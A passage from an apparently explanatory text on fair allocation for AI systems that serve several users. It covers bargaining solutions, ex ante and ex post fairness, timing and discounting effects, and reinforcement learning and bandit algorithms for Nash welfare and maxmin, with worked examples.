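| Gains | 57% | 50% | 97% |
| Fractions of the largest gain | 70% | 70% | 33% |

Equalising levels gives Ana 2.86, less than the 4 she would get by leaving. Both of the other rules give her more than 4, but only the equal-fractions rule gives the same outcome if her utilities are rescaled.

The economist Ehud Kalai proposed the equal-gains rule in 1977. Its main attraction is that nobody loses when new options appear and the disagreement point stays the same. However, it can waste available gains. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and Ben has only half a week of tasks, the rule chooses (2, 2), although (5, 2) would give Ana more and Ben the same. If Ben then finds more tasks, both users rise to 2.86. Leximin would have chosen (5, 2) at first, but Ana would then have dropped from 5 to 2.86.

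### Maximin relative improvement

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) points out that methods for training one predictor for several groups of people already use these rules. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the highest error of any group, which is maxmin applied to levels. *Maximin explained variance* maximises the smallest reduction in error from a baseline for any group, which is maxmin applied to gains. *Minimax regret* minimises the largest shortfall, measured as the gap between a group's error and the lowest error possible for that group.

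Han and colleagues propose to maximise the smallest *relative improvement*, which for each group is

(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

The baseline is a trivial prediction, such as everyone's average income. If we treat lower error as higher utility and the baseline as the disagreement point, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. For two groups, the reason is that raising either fraction from the efficient outcome where they are equal would lower the other, so no other outcome has a higher minimum. With more groups, equal fractions may be wasteful, and Han and colleagues use leximin on the fractions instead. If the baseline is itself an available model, no group ends up worse than the baseline, since choosing it would give every group a fraction of 0.

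Han and colleagues define each group's best outcome differently from the version of the solution described earlier. They take it from a model trained for that group alone, even if the model would harm the others, while the earlier version counts only gains that leave the other user at the disagreement point or above. With Ana's fallback of 4, their definition would give her 62.5% of the week instead of 70%.

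Bargaining theory also assumes a convex feasible set. Han and colleagues prove that no lotteries are needed when the measure of error is convex, as in linear regression, because a blend of two models then has an error no higher than the average of their two errors. They leave open how far their results apply to models with more parameters than the data can determine.

In their experiment, they predicted the incomes of full-time workers from the 2018 American Community Survey. They covered 50 states, split workers by sex or by race, and used one of four features at a time, which made 400 cases. In 26% of these, the feature could reduce one group's error by more than twice as much as the other's. In the most striking case, which used age to predict income in North Dakota, the possible reduction was about ten times larger for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimax regret achieved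 82% of the possible reduction for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, leaving them worse off than the baseline. Maximin relative improvement achieved 57% for both groups.

The method makes the percentages equal by construction, so how often groups differ in this way is the more informative finding. The percentages also don't show how large the gains are. Suppose the error could fall by 100 units for non-white workers and by 10 for white workers. Changing from minimax regret to relative improvement then raises the error for non-white workers by 25 units and lowers it for white workers by about 13. If a unit of error does the same harm in both groups, this change is hard to defend as a way of helping the worse-off. It is easier to defend when units are not comparable, or when each group has an equal claim to whatever the model can do for it.

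Relative improvement is also hard to estimate for a user like Cem, because it divides by the user's largest possible gain. Han and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee that weakens as the smallest of these gains across users approaches zero.

### An adversary who picks the weights

Maxmin is also the best strategy in Cousins's game, where an opponent decides who the player will be. Many training methods use a version in which the opponent instead assigns the users weights that add up to 1, to minimize the weighted sum of their utilities. If the assistant moves first, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst-off user, so the weighted sum equals the lowest utility.

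If the adversary moves first and puts a weight w on Ana, the weighted sum is 10xw + 4(1 − x)(1 − w), which equals 4(1 − w) + (14w − 4)x. At w = 2/7 the last term is zero, and the assistant gets about 2.86 whatever it does. At any other weight, it could get more by giving one user the whole week. The result is the same whoever moves first, as it is whenever the feasible set is convex.

Harsanyi also objects that people who choose by maximin behind Rawls's veil of ignorance act as if they were almost certain to end up worst off. The adversary's weights measure how certain they would have to be. When Cem is among the users, the adversary puts about 97% of the weight on him, so an impartial judge who maximised expected utility would accept maxmin's division only if the judge expected to be Cem with about 97% probability. With Ana and Ben alone, the probability of being Ben would have to be 5/7,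 which is pessimistic but well short of certainty. The objection is therefore strongest when one user is much harder to please than the rest.

Training can imitate the adversary by repeatedly raising the weight of the group doing worst. For more complex models, Han and colleagues multiply each group's weight by a factor that is larger when the group's relative improvement is lower, then continue training with the new weights.

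The timing of the adversary's choice matters if the assistant has to spend the whole week on one user. Without a lottery, one user is sure to get 0. A lottery that picks Ana with probability 2/7 gives both users an expected utility of about 2.86. In Cousins's version of the game, the adversary chooses the weights knowing these odds but not the result of the draw. If it could wait for the result, it would put all the weight on the loser, and the lottery would be worth 0.

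## Fair chances, fair outcomes and fairness over time

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the assistant's only free slot on Friday, and the assistant tosses a coin for it. Whoever gets the slot has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. Before the toss, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. After the toss, the minimum and the product are both 0. The sum is 1 before and after.

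A judgement is *ex ante* if it rests on the users' expected utilities before chance is resolved, and *ex post* if it rests on what each user has afterwards. The distinction matters for Nash social welfare and maxmin, but not for the sum, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The earlier calculations were ex ante, because they let the assistant toss coins and then applied each rule to the expected utilities.

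### The argument for the coin

The economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's theorem with an example in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance, but Harsanyi's premises imply that the two policies are equally good.

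This follows from the premise that the government's own preferences fit expected utility theory. The theory's independence axiom implies that if two outcomes are equally good, any lottery between them is as good as either. Someone who thinks the coin is strictly better must reject this for the government's preferences, but can still accept that the government should follow the citizens' unanimous preferences. The same problem arises in bargaining theory. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can be read as the choice of someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

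Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite a court case to support lotteries. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, which puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Guarding against partiality is a good reason for an AI system to use lotteries, since its users may be unable to check why it favoured one of them. This reason applies even if a fair chance has no value in itself.

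Harsanyi replied that accidents of birth and life history already amount to a lottery, and asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer. Few people would want to reassign everyone's genes at random, for example. Epstein and Segal answer that a lottery is called for only when the competing claims are equally strong. If a natural accident was already a fair draw, a second draw may add nothing. This seems right, but it leaves open which accidents count as fair draws. For example, Ana may have asked for the slot first by luck, or because she has a faster connection.

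Epstein and Segal also replace the independence axiom with two other requirements. The first is that if two options are equally good overall, a lottery giving them chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one with the chances reversed. The second is that if the users disagree about which of these two options is better, a fair coin toss between them is better than either. Together with some standard conditions, these requirements imply that welfare is a quadratic function of the users' expected utilities, built from the utilities, their squares and the products of pairs. The product of two users' expected utilities has this form, but a product of three or more does not.

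### The argument for judging outcomes

Suppose Ana and Ben could split the slot, but switching between their tasks would waste a tenth of it, leaving each with 0.45. Maxmin and Nash social welfare both favour the coin ex ante, because it gives each user an expected 0.5, but they favour the split ex post. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an example of this kind to argue for the ex post view. They do not want to call a policy fair if it treats someone unfairly every time it runs and is fair only on average.

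An assistant that chooses the split follows expected utility theory but gives up Harsanyi's unanimity premise, because both users would prefer a coin flip. A defender of the split can reply that agreeing to a gamble is different from accepting its result, and that the flip is certain to leave one user with nothing. This reply is persuasive if the slot is Ben's last chance to get help before a medical deadline, but much less so if the slot is for choosing music.

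When the slot cannot be split, the ex post minimum is 0 whether the assistant tosses a coin or gives Ana the slot. The assistant may then toss a coin, but it has no reason to prefer doing so. Under ex post leximin, even a small difference in value breaks this tie. If the slot were worth 1.01 to Ana, the assistant would give it to her for certain.

On the ex post view, a designer who averages Nash social welfare over outcomes must also choose between two forms of it, the product and the geometric mean. Both rank sure outcomes in the same way, but their averages can rank lotteries differently. For example, a coin toss between (0, 0) and (3, 3) has a higher average product than a sure (2, 2), at 4.5 against 4, but a lower average geometric mean, at 1.5 against 2. By choosing a form, the designer also decides how cautious the assistant should be.

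*Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) surveys this debate and describes proposals that combine the two views. For illustration, we could average the ex ante minimum and the expected ex post minimum. Giving Ana the slot then scores 0, the coin toss 0.25 and the split 0.45. This ranking probably matches many people's reactions, but it violates both of Harsanyi's premises. It ranks the coin toss above the two equally good outcomes it could produce, and it ranks the split above the coin toss even though both users prefer the coin toss.

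The conflict matters less when small decisions recur. If the assistant tosses a coin for each of 100 slots, the less lucky user gets about 46 on average. Taking turns gives each user exactly 50, so it is at least as good on either view. But this assumes the designer judges the 100 slots together.

### One task at a time, or all together

Suppose the assistant has two tasks and can do each in one of two ways. Task 1 can give Ana and Ben utilities of (3, 0) or (1, 1), and task 2 can give them (0, 3) or (1, 1). If the assistant applies maxmin or Nash social welfare to each task separately, it chooses (1, 1) both times, for a total of (2, 2). If it applies either rule to the combined totals, it favours Ana in task 1 and Ben in task 2, for a total of (3, 3). Judging the tasks separately leaves each user with 1 less. If the assistant maximises the sum of utilities instead, it reaches (3, 3) either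 way.

Lotteries within each task reduce the loss but don't remove it. In task 1, the product of expected utilities is highest when the assistant chooses (3, 0) with probability 1/4, which gives expected utilities of (1.5, 0.75). Using the same lottery in task 2 with the users' roles swapped brings each user's expected total to 2.25.

To reach (3, 3), the assistant has to remember task 1 when it does task 2. If it favours Ana in task 1 and then judges task 2 without considering task 1, it will choose (1, 1), and the totals will be (4, 1). Ben would have done better if the assistant had treated the tasks separately from the start, so he has good reason to object to a plan that serves Ana first unless he can rely on the assistant to keep a record of task 1.

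Judging fairness over time also requires deciding how long a period to count. If the assistant counts what it did for Ana last month, it may refuse her urgent request today because she has already had a lot of help. A longer period leaves more room for trades that benefit both users, but it makes them wait longer for fair treatment and depend more on predictions about future tasks.

### Myerson's timing effect

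The result can also depend on when users settle a rule's terms. Suppose there is an even chance that Ben will be away next week. If he is away, Ana will have the assistant to herself, giving her a utility of 10 and Ben 0. If he is there, they will divide the week as before. If they wait to find out, the Nash solution gives each half the week when Ben is there, so their expected utilities are 7.5 for Ana and 1 for Ben.

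Suppose they settle the terms before they know whether Ben will be there. If Ana's share when Ben is there is x, her expected utility is 5 + 5x and his is 2 − 2x. The product is 10(1 − x²), which is largest at x = 0, so Ben gets the whole week whenever he is there, and the expected utilities are 5 and 2. Ana would rather wait for the news, and Ben would rather settle now. Maxmin also gives Ben the whole week if they settle early, but only five-sevenths of it if they wait. Maximizing the sum gives Ana the whole week in both cases.

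Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that this difference between the sum and its rivals is general. Let f be a rule that picks an outcome from each feasible set, and suppose the real set will turn out to be S with probability λ and T otherwise. The rule is *linear* if

f(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T).

The left side gives the users' expected utilities if they decide before learning which set is real, and the right side gives them if they decide afterwards. Myerson shows that any linear, Pareto-efficient rule must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities.

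A weaker condition, *concavity*, requires only that nobody expects to lose by deciding early. Myerson proves that a concave, efficient rule that also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Egalitarian rules here resemble Kalai's equal-gains rule. In the example, that rule gives each user 2 if they decide early and an average of about 1.43 if they wait. It does this by wasting some of the assistant's time. The Nash solution is efficient and satisfies independence, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it can't be concave, as Ana's loss from deciding early shows.

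*Relative utilitarianism* is the main candidate for a designer who wants to avoid the timing effect without comparing the users' utility scales. It maximises the sum of the users' gains, each measured as a fraction of that user's largest possible gain. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives it by replacing Nash's independence axiom with a weak form of linearity. Peitler derives it from the requirement that randomising should neither help nor hurt, along with other standard axioms. But when Ana and Ben divide a week, every division ties under this rule, as it did under the 0-to-1 convention described earlier.

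### Memory and changed plans

Fan and colleagues describe an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair over time, it has to know who got their favourite in previous weeks. They illustrate this with an example in which one of n users, chosen at random, first gets a benefit of 1. The assistant must then give 1 to everyone except one person of its choice. If it remembers who has already benefited, it can leave that person out, and everyone ends up with 1. If it doesn't remember, it leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone ends up with 0, which makes the product of their benefits 0.

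In this example, the assistant needs memory only if we judge policies by their actual outcomes. An assistant with no memory could choose at random which user to leave out, which would give everyone an expected total of 1. Judged ex ante, that is as good as the policy with memory.

An assistant that maximises expected ex post welfare needs to remember each user's total so far. With that record, it has no reason to abandon its original plan, because it maximises the expected value of a single number that depends on the final totals. But after the coin gives Ana the Friday slot, an ex ante assistant could recalculate, notice that another toss would be fairer than giving her the slot for certain, and toss again. If it kept doing so, nobody would ever get the slot.

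Epstein and Segal give an example in which recalculating changes a plan only once. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and both are worth 3. The product of expected utilities is highest if they toss a coin for the health and take one unit of money each, so that each expects 7. Suppose person 1 wins the toss and the planner then applies the product to actual utilities. Dividing the money equally gives utilities of (12, 2), with a product of 24, while giving it all to person 2 gives (10, 3), with a product of 30, so the planner will break the agreement and give person 2 all the money.

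An ex post planner would have intended from the start to give all the money to the loser. This plan is consistent, but each person expects 6.5 from it and 7 from the plan that divides the money equally, so both would prefer the equal division.

Epstein and Segal keep the original plan by counting the chances people had as well as what they received. If the coin had landed the other way, the utilities would have been (2, 12). Adding these to the actual utilities before multiplying gives 14 × 14 = 196 for the equal division and 12 × 15 = 180 for giving person 2 all the money, so the planner keeps its promise. Similarly, the assistant must record that Ben had a fair chance of getting the slot, or the coin will not settle anything between him and Ana. The objection is that Ben's lost chance does him no good now, and a designer who finds this decisive should probably have judged outcomes from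 the beginning.

### When the users' beliefs differ

So far we have assumed that the users agree about the probabilities. When they disagree, even a weighted sum can lead to a conflict between ex ante and ex post. Mongin and Pivato explain that respecting everyone's preferences before the event is compatible with judging outcomes by expected utility when people share the same probabilities, but generally not when their probabilities differ.

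Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what an assistant must do if it fully respects the users' ex ante preferences. At each step, a Pareto-efficient policy maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the users' initial weights, P₁ is the probability that user 1's beliefs gave to everything the assistant has observed, given its actions, and E₁ is user 1's expected utility according to those same beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for user 2. A user whose beliefs predicted the observations better therefore gains priority. If the users share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights never change, which is Harsanyi's result.

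In the earlier cake example, Alice gave red a probability of 90% and Bob gave it 10%. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's. With the weights rescaled to 0.9 and 0.1, giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while dividing it scores 20. The shift can become extreme over many observations. If Ana gives each day's events twice the probability that Ben does, her weight relative to his grows about a thousandfold in ten days.

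The shift in weights settles a bet that Alice and Bob wanted only because at least one of them was wrong. Whatever the true probability that the cake is red, the bet gives them a total expected utility of 30, while dividing the cake gives them 40. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) notes that such bargains are socially suboptimal when the assistant is better informed than the users, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together. An assistant that evaluated everything using its own probabilities could return to fixed weights, but it would sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

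Critch's result assumes that the users know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That could describe two companies that have negotiated at length, but it is a poor description of two housemates, one of whom has read less about the subject. It seems wrong for that housemate to lose influence over the assistant for having read less. Critch also notes that the result does not ensure that both users do better than they would without an agreement, and that users may gain by misreporting their beliefs.

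### When some users are more patient

Differences in patience cause a similar problem. Suppose the assistant can spend each day on Ana's tasks, worth 0.5 to her, or on Ben's, worth 0.3 to him. Ana values each day half as much as the day before, while Ben values each day 90% as much as the day before. The numbers come from Pitis's example of one person choosing between play and work. The table gives the sum of the two users' discounted utilities.

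| Plan | Sum, judged today |
|---|---|
| Ana every day | 1.00 |
| Ben every day | 3.00 |
| Ana today, then Ben | 3.20 |
| Ana for two days, then Ben | 3.18 |

The best plan is to help Ana today and Ben from tomorrow. But if the assistant recalculates each day with the same weights, it will get the same table and postpone helping Ben again. It will then help Ana every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

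Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the assistant's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, do not change as time passes, and are indifferent whenever all the users are. If the users can have any discount rates, these conditions cannot all hold while the assistant's reward depends only on the current situation and action. When Ana is indifferent between two plans, the choice depends only on Ben's preferences, so the assistant must discount the future as he does. When Ben is indifferent, it must discount as Ana does, and it cannot do both if their rates differ.

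Letting the reward depend on history solves this. After each day, the assistant multiplies each user's weight by that user's discount factor. On the second day, Ana's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. Helping Ben from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while helping Ana for one more day first scores 2.68, so the assistant keeps to its plan. The assistant has to store only one extra number per user.

But keeping the plan gives the patient user more and more control. After ten days, Ana's weight is less than 0.3% of Ben's, even though she still cares about her present needs as much as ever. Pitis also objects that preferences on the first day should not control all later decisions, and proposes *historical discounting*, in which the assistant blends its old weights with new ones at each step. In a version of the example where the desire for daily play gradually becomes a desire for occasional play,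 keeping 90% of the old weights at each step achieves a value of 3.105 out of a possible 3.2, as measured by the first day's planner. The agent still adapts, and eventually plays every tenth day instead of working forever.

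## Computing fair policies in reinforcement learning

The examples so far have been small enough to solve by hand. A real assistant acts many times, and each action may change what it can do next. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions, too many for a designer to list and compare.

For a single user, or for a weighted sum of several users' rewards, reinforcement learning can work backwards instead of listing every possible plan. The best plan for the afternoon doesn't depend on what anyone received in the morning, so the assistant can work out the afternoon first and then choose the best morning. This doesn't work for Nash social welfare or maxmin, because how much it matters to help Ben in the afternoon depends on how much he gets in total. Suppose for now that the designer knows every user's rewards and the effects of every action. The difficulty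 of finding a fair policy then depends mostly on whether the designer applies the welfare function to users' expected totals or to the totals they actually receive.

### Solving for visit frequencies

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, handle expected totals by choosing how often the assistant does each thing, instead of choosing the policy directly. Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that at step h the assistant is in situation s, usually called a *state*, and takes action a. If rᵢ(s, a) is the reward this brings user i, the policy's value to that user is

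Vᵢ(q) = Σ q_h(s, a) rᵢ(s, a),

where the sum covers all steps, states and actions. The value is linear in the frequencies, although it is not linear in the policy.

The frequencies must be ones that some policy could produce. None can be negative, and those for the first step must match the probabilities of the starting states. After that, the assistant must be in each state exactly as often as its earlier actions lead there:

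Σₐ q_{h+1}(s, a) = Σ q_h(s′, a) P(s | s′, a).

Here P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a in state s′ leads to state s, and the sum on the right covers all earlier states s′ and actions a. These constraints are linear too, so the feasible frequencies form a convex set.

For maxmin, the designer solves a *linear programme*, which has a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximise t, subject to Vᵢ(q) ≥ t for every user i and the constraints on q.

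For Nash social welfare, the problem is

maximise log V₁(q) + … + log Vₙ(q), subject to the constraints on q.

This objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Standard software solves both problems efficiently. In state s at step h, the policy should choose action a with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s at that step. For the Nash bargaining solution, we replace each Vᵢ(q) with Vᵢ(q) − dᵢ, where dᵢ is user i's disagreement utility.

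The Gini rules, which give larger weights to users who rank lower, also lead to a linear programme, but with one constraint for every ordering of the users. Ten users have more than 3.6 million orderings. Mandal and Gan point out that, for any proposed solution, the solver only has to check the ordering that ranks the users by their values under that solution.

A small example shows how the frequencies work. In the morning, the assistant either works for Ana, which is worth 2 to her, or requests access to Ben's files, which it gets half the time. In the afternoon, it works for Ben if it has access, which is worth 8 to him. Otherwise it works for Ana, which is worth another 2 to her. Let x be the probability that it requests access. It then has access in the afternoon with probability x/2, so the values are

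V_Ana = 2(1 − x) + 2(1 − x/2) = 4 − 3x and V_Ben = 8 × x/2 = 4x.

The sum of the two users' expected values is 4 + x, which is largest when the assistant always requests access, giving values of (1, 4). Maxmin sets 4 − 3x equal to 4x, so x = 4/7 and each user's expected value is about 2.29. Nash social welfare is largest where the derivative of log(4 − 3x) + log 4x is zero, at x = 2/3, giving values of about (2, 2.67).

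The programmes have one unknown for every combination of step, state and action. With 20 steps, 1,000 states and ten actions, there are 200,000 unknowns, which is manageable. But for a language model, the state is the whole conversation so far, and there are too many possible conversations to list. Larger systems therefore need methods that learn approximate solutions.

### When every run has to be fair

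In any single run of the example, the users end up with (4, 0), (2, 0) or (0, 8), so the product of what they receive is always 0, even though the product of their expected values can reach 5.33. Over several days, an assistant that remembered helping Ana could help Ben next. Visit frequencies can't help plan this, because they measure how often the assistant helps each user on average, not whether it helps both in the same run.

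Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the expected Nash welfare of what users receive is much harder than maximising the Nash welfare of their expected totals. Suppose an assistant has to hand out m indivisible items among n users, one item per step, with one state for each item and no randomness. The best policy is the allocation with the highest Nash welfare. Earlier work had shown that approximating the best allocation to within some constant factor above 1 is NP-hard, so approximating the best policy to within that factor is NP-hard too. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems. With three users and 40 items, there are already about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible allocations.

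The version with expected totals avoids this because it allows lotteries. Giving Ana an item with probability 0.3 is as good for her, in expectation, as giving her 30% of it, so the items are effectively divisible.

The result concerns the hardest cases, and some small problems are still manageable. If utilities are small whole numbers, a designer can make the users' running totals part of the state and then work backwards as usual. With totals between 0 and 99, each state has 10,000 possible combinations of totals for two users and a trillion for six.

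### Q-learning with a memory of past rewards

For larger problems, Fan and colleagues adapt Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate of total future reward for each state and action. Their version, Welfare Q-Learning, stores a separate estimate for each user and also records the rewards each user has received in the current run. To choose an action, the assistant adds each user's past rewards to their estimated future rewards and applies the welfare function to the totals.

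Suppose that Ana has received 4 so far and Ben has received 1. According to the table, one action will bring them a further (3, 1) and another (1, 2). If we count only future rewards, the first action has the higher Nash welfare, with a product of 3 against 2. If we include past rewards, the totals are (7, 2) and (5, 3), and the second action has the higher product, 15 against 14.

After each action, the assistant moves the table entry toward the reward it just received plus the estimated future rewards from the new state. For this update, it picks the best next action using only the table, not past rewards. The estimates therefore describe what would happen if it ignored past rewards from the next step on. Fan and colleagues treat them as a cautious guide to what is achievable and do not claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

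The claimed proof that the table converges seems to have a gap. It requires that updating two slightly different tables always brings them closer together. Suppose that two actions offer almost equally good futures, with predicted rewards for two users of (4, 1) and (1, 4). A tiny change in one estimate can switch the choice between them, which changes each user's predicted reward by 3. The experiments therefore support the method better than the proof does.

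Fan and colleagues tested it in two simulated grid worlds. In one, a taxi carries passengers one at a time between several pairs of locations, and each pair counts as a user. In the other, an agent collects gold, gems and swords, which appear and disappear at random, and each type of object counts as a user. They compared the method with three others:

- maximising a weighted sum, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare
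- using the same table without the record of past rewards
- switching at regular intervals between policies that each serve one user

Welfare Q-Learning had the highest average Nash welfare in both worlds, over 50 runs. The weighted sum did worst on this measure in the taxi world, because no choice of weights made the taxi serve every route. Switching between policies did nearly as well as Welfare Q-Learning there, after a search for the best switching interval, 227 steps. It did worse in the object-collecting world, because an agent looking only for gold walks past nearby gems.

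Fan and colleagues also used the object-collecting world to test how the scale of rewards affects each agent. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, the agent that maximised a weighted sum went from neglecting swords to neglecting gems, while the agent that maximised Nash welfare kept collecting roughly the same mixture. However, the Nash welfare agent learned more slowly as the number of users grew. They also added a small constant to each total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which makes the scale invariance only approximate.

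### Learning in an unknown environment

Mandal and Gan consider an assistant that knows the users' rewards but not where its actions lead. They first ask which welfare function it should maximise, and propose four axioms for ranking policies:

1. Pareto optimality: a policy ranks higher than another if it is better for some user and worse for none.
2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each user's values under them.
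3. Anonymity: exchanging the users' reward functions makes no difference.
4. Continuity: if a policy ranks between two others, some blend of the visit frequencies of those two ranks equal to it.

They adapt Nakamura and Kaneko's argument to show that only Nash social welfare, or a rule that ranks policies the same way, satisfies all four. The proof requires at least four actions in every state.

Maxmin fails the first axiom because it ranks (1, 1) equal to (1, 2), and it also fails the second. In one of Mandal and Gan's examples, one policy gives two users 0.5 each per step and another gives them 0.75 and 0.375, so maxmin prefers the first policy. Multiplying the second user's rewards by four leaves all the ratios unchanged, but the values become (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5), and maxmin now prefers the second policy. Gini rules with positive weights satisfy the first axiom but fail the second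 in similar examples. With weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off user, the two policies score 0.5 and 0.45 before the rescaling and 0.8 and 0.9 after.

The result depends mainly on the second axiom, which rules out comparisons between users. The result therefore matters little to a designer who can make those comparisons.

As shown earlier, Nash social welfare guarantees each user at least 1/n of their best outcome, so nobody gets less than 1/n of what maxmin would give them. Mandal and Gan show that a user can end up very close to this limit. In a two-user case of their example, one action gives each user 0.01, and another gives the first user 0.0001 and the second user 1. Maxmin always takes the first action. The Nash policy takes each action half the time, which reduces the first user's value to about 0.005 and raises the second user's to about 0.5.

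The assistant learns where its actions lead by acting over a series of *episodes*, each H steps long. Before each episode, it considers all the models of the environment consistent with its experience, and follows the policy that would give the highest welfare under the most favourable of them. If that model is too optimistic, the assistant finds out from the results. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the total gap in welfare between the best policy and the policies the assistant used.

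Mandal and Gan prove that, ignoring logarithms, regret over T episodes grows no faster than H²S√(AT) for maxmin and the Gini rules, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For Nash welfare with n users, their bound is nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT). They also prove that in some environments no algorithm can keep regret for Nash welfare below an amount proportional to n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT), so exponential growth with n is unavoidable.

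Part of this growth comes from the units. Each user's value can be as high as H, so the product can be as high as Hⁿ. Dividing every user's value by H changes the bound to nHS√(AT), which is no longer exponential in n, but it also shrinks the objective. If each of 20 users gets half of the maximum, the product is about one millionth, so an error that looks small can exceed the whole objective. The bounds for maxmin and Nash welfare use different units, so they do not directly show that maxmin is easier to learn.

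The bound for maxmin improves to HS√(AT) if users care about their totals across all episodes, because a different user can then be worst off in each episode without lowering the smallest total. Mandal and Gan's paper is purely theoretical.

### Learning the weights for maxmin

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a maxmin method that works with neural networks and needs no model of the environment. It builds on the adversary described earlier, who weights the users to make the assistant's best weighted sum as low as possible. For any fixed weights, the assistant has a single reward to maximise, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

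The right weights aren't enough to find a fair policy, because policies can tie under them, as they did when Ana and Ben divided a week. Suppose the assistant can give Ana and Ben rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at every step. The adversary's best weights are one half each. Choosing between the first two actions with equal probability achieves the maxmin value of 1.5 per step, but always choosing (3, 0) has the same weighted score. Software that looks for one best action may return that policy, which leaves Ben with nothing.

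Park and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the assistant's choices are. With a bonus of strength 0.5, the assistant chooses the three actions about 42%, 42% and 16% of the time, and each user's expected reward is about 1.42 per step. A smaller bonus brings that reward closer to 1.5.

Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It updates its value estimates by a form of Q-learning that includes the entropy bonus, with the weighted sum of the users' rewards as the reward.
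2. It makes several copies of the neural network, trains each briefly with slightly different weights, and estimates from the results how the achievable score changes with each weight.
3. It changes the weights in the direction that lowers the score. Since a user who is doing well adds more to the score per unit of weight, this moves weight toward users who are doing badly.

The main test was a simulated road junction with traffic from four directions, heavier from the north and south. Each direction counted as a user, and its reward was the negative of the total time its cars spent waiting. The worst-off direction scored −1,455 with the new method, compared with −2,397 when the controller maximised the average reward and −1,837 with an earlier maxmin method. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues turned off the weight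 updates, the gap between the busy and quiet directions widened again. The estimates in step 2 needed about 20 copies to be accurate enough.

These results show that the method can raise the minimum in a fairly realistic simulation. Whether the outcome is fair, however, depends on whether the users are roads or drivers. If two roads have the same total waiting time, each driver on the quieter road waits longer on average, so a rule that is fair to roads may be unfair to drivers. The comparison with the earlier maxmin method is a little uneven, because that method is designed for a high expected minimum within each run, while Park and colleagues scored all the methods by the minimum of the expected totals.

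In a second test, an agent collected objects in a simulated maze with four rooms. One object counted for the first user and three for the second. The new method collected an average of 0.96 objects for the first user and 2.88 for the second, against 0.76 and 2.56 for maximising the average reward. A single policy could have collected everything, so the users' interests didn't conflict. Maximising the average did worse because the agent had not learned well enough, so the result is weak evidence about which objective is fairer.

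### Users who share each choice

Much of the theory of fair learning uses a simpler setting called a *bandit* problem. The assistant repeatedly picks one of k options without knowing their average rewards, and its choice doesn't affect what it can do later. Research on fair bandits uses Nash welfare in two ways. In the first, every choice gives each of several users a reward, and Nash welfare is the product or geometric mean of their rewards. For example, an assistant might choose a format for a household's daily news summary.

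Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, report that earlier algorithms for maximizing the product of users' utilities achieved regret of order √T over T rounds. They study the geometric mean instead because doubling every user's utility doubles it, whereas the product grows by a factor of 2ᴺ for N users. The two objectives have the same best policy when average rewards stay fixed, but the geometric mean is harder to learn. With k actions, their algorithm has regret of order k^(2/N) T^((N−1)/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly with T.

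The difficulty comes from users whose utility is close to zero. If nine users have a utility of 1 and the tenth has 0, the geometric mean is 0. Raising the tenth user's utility to 0.001 raises the mean to about 0.5. An assistant must therefore estimate very small utilities extremely accurately. With N users, regret per round after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/N). Ignoring constants and the number of options, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 rounds with two users and ten billion with ten.

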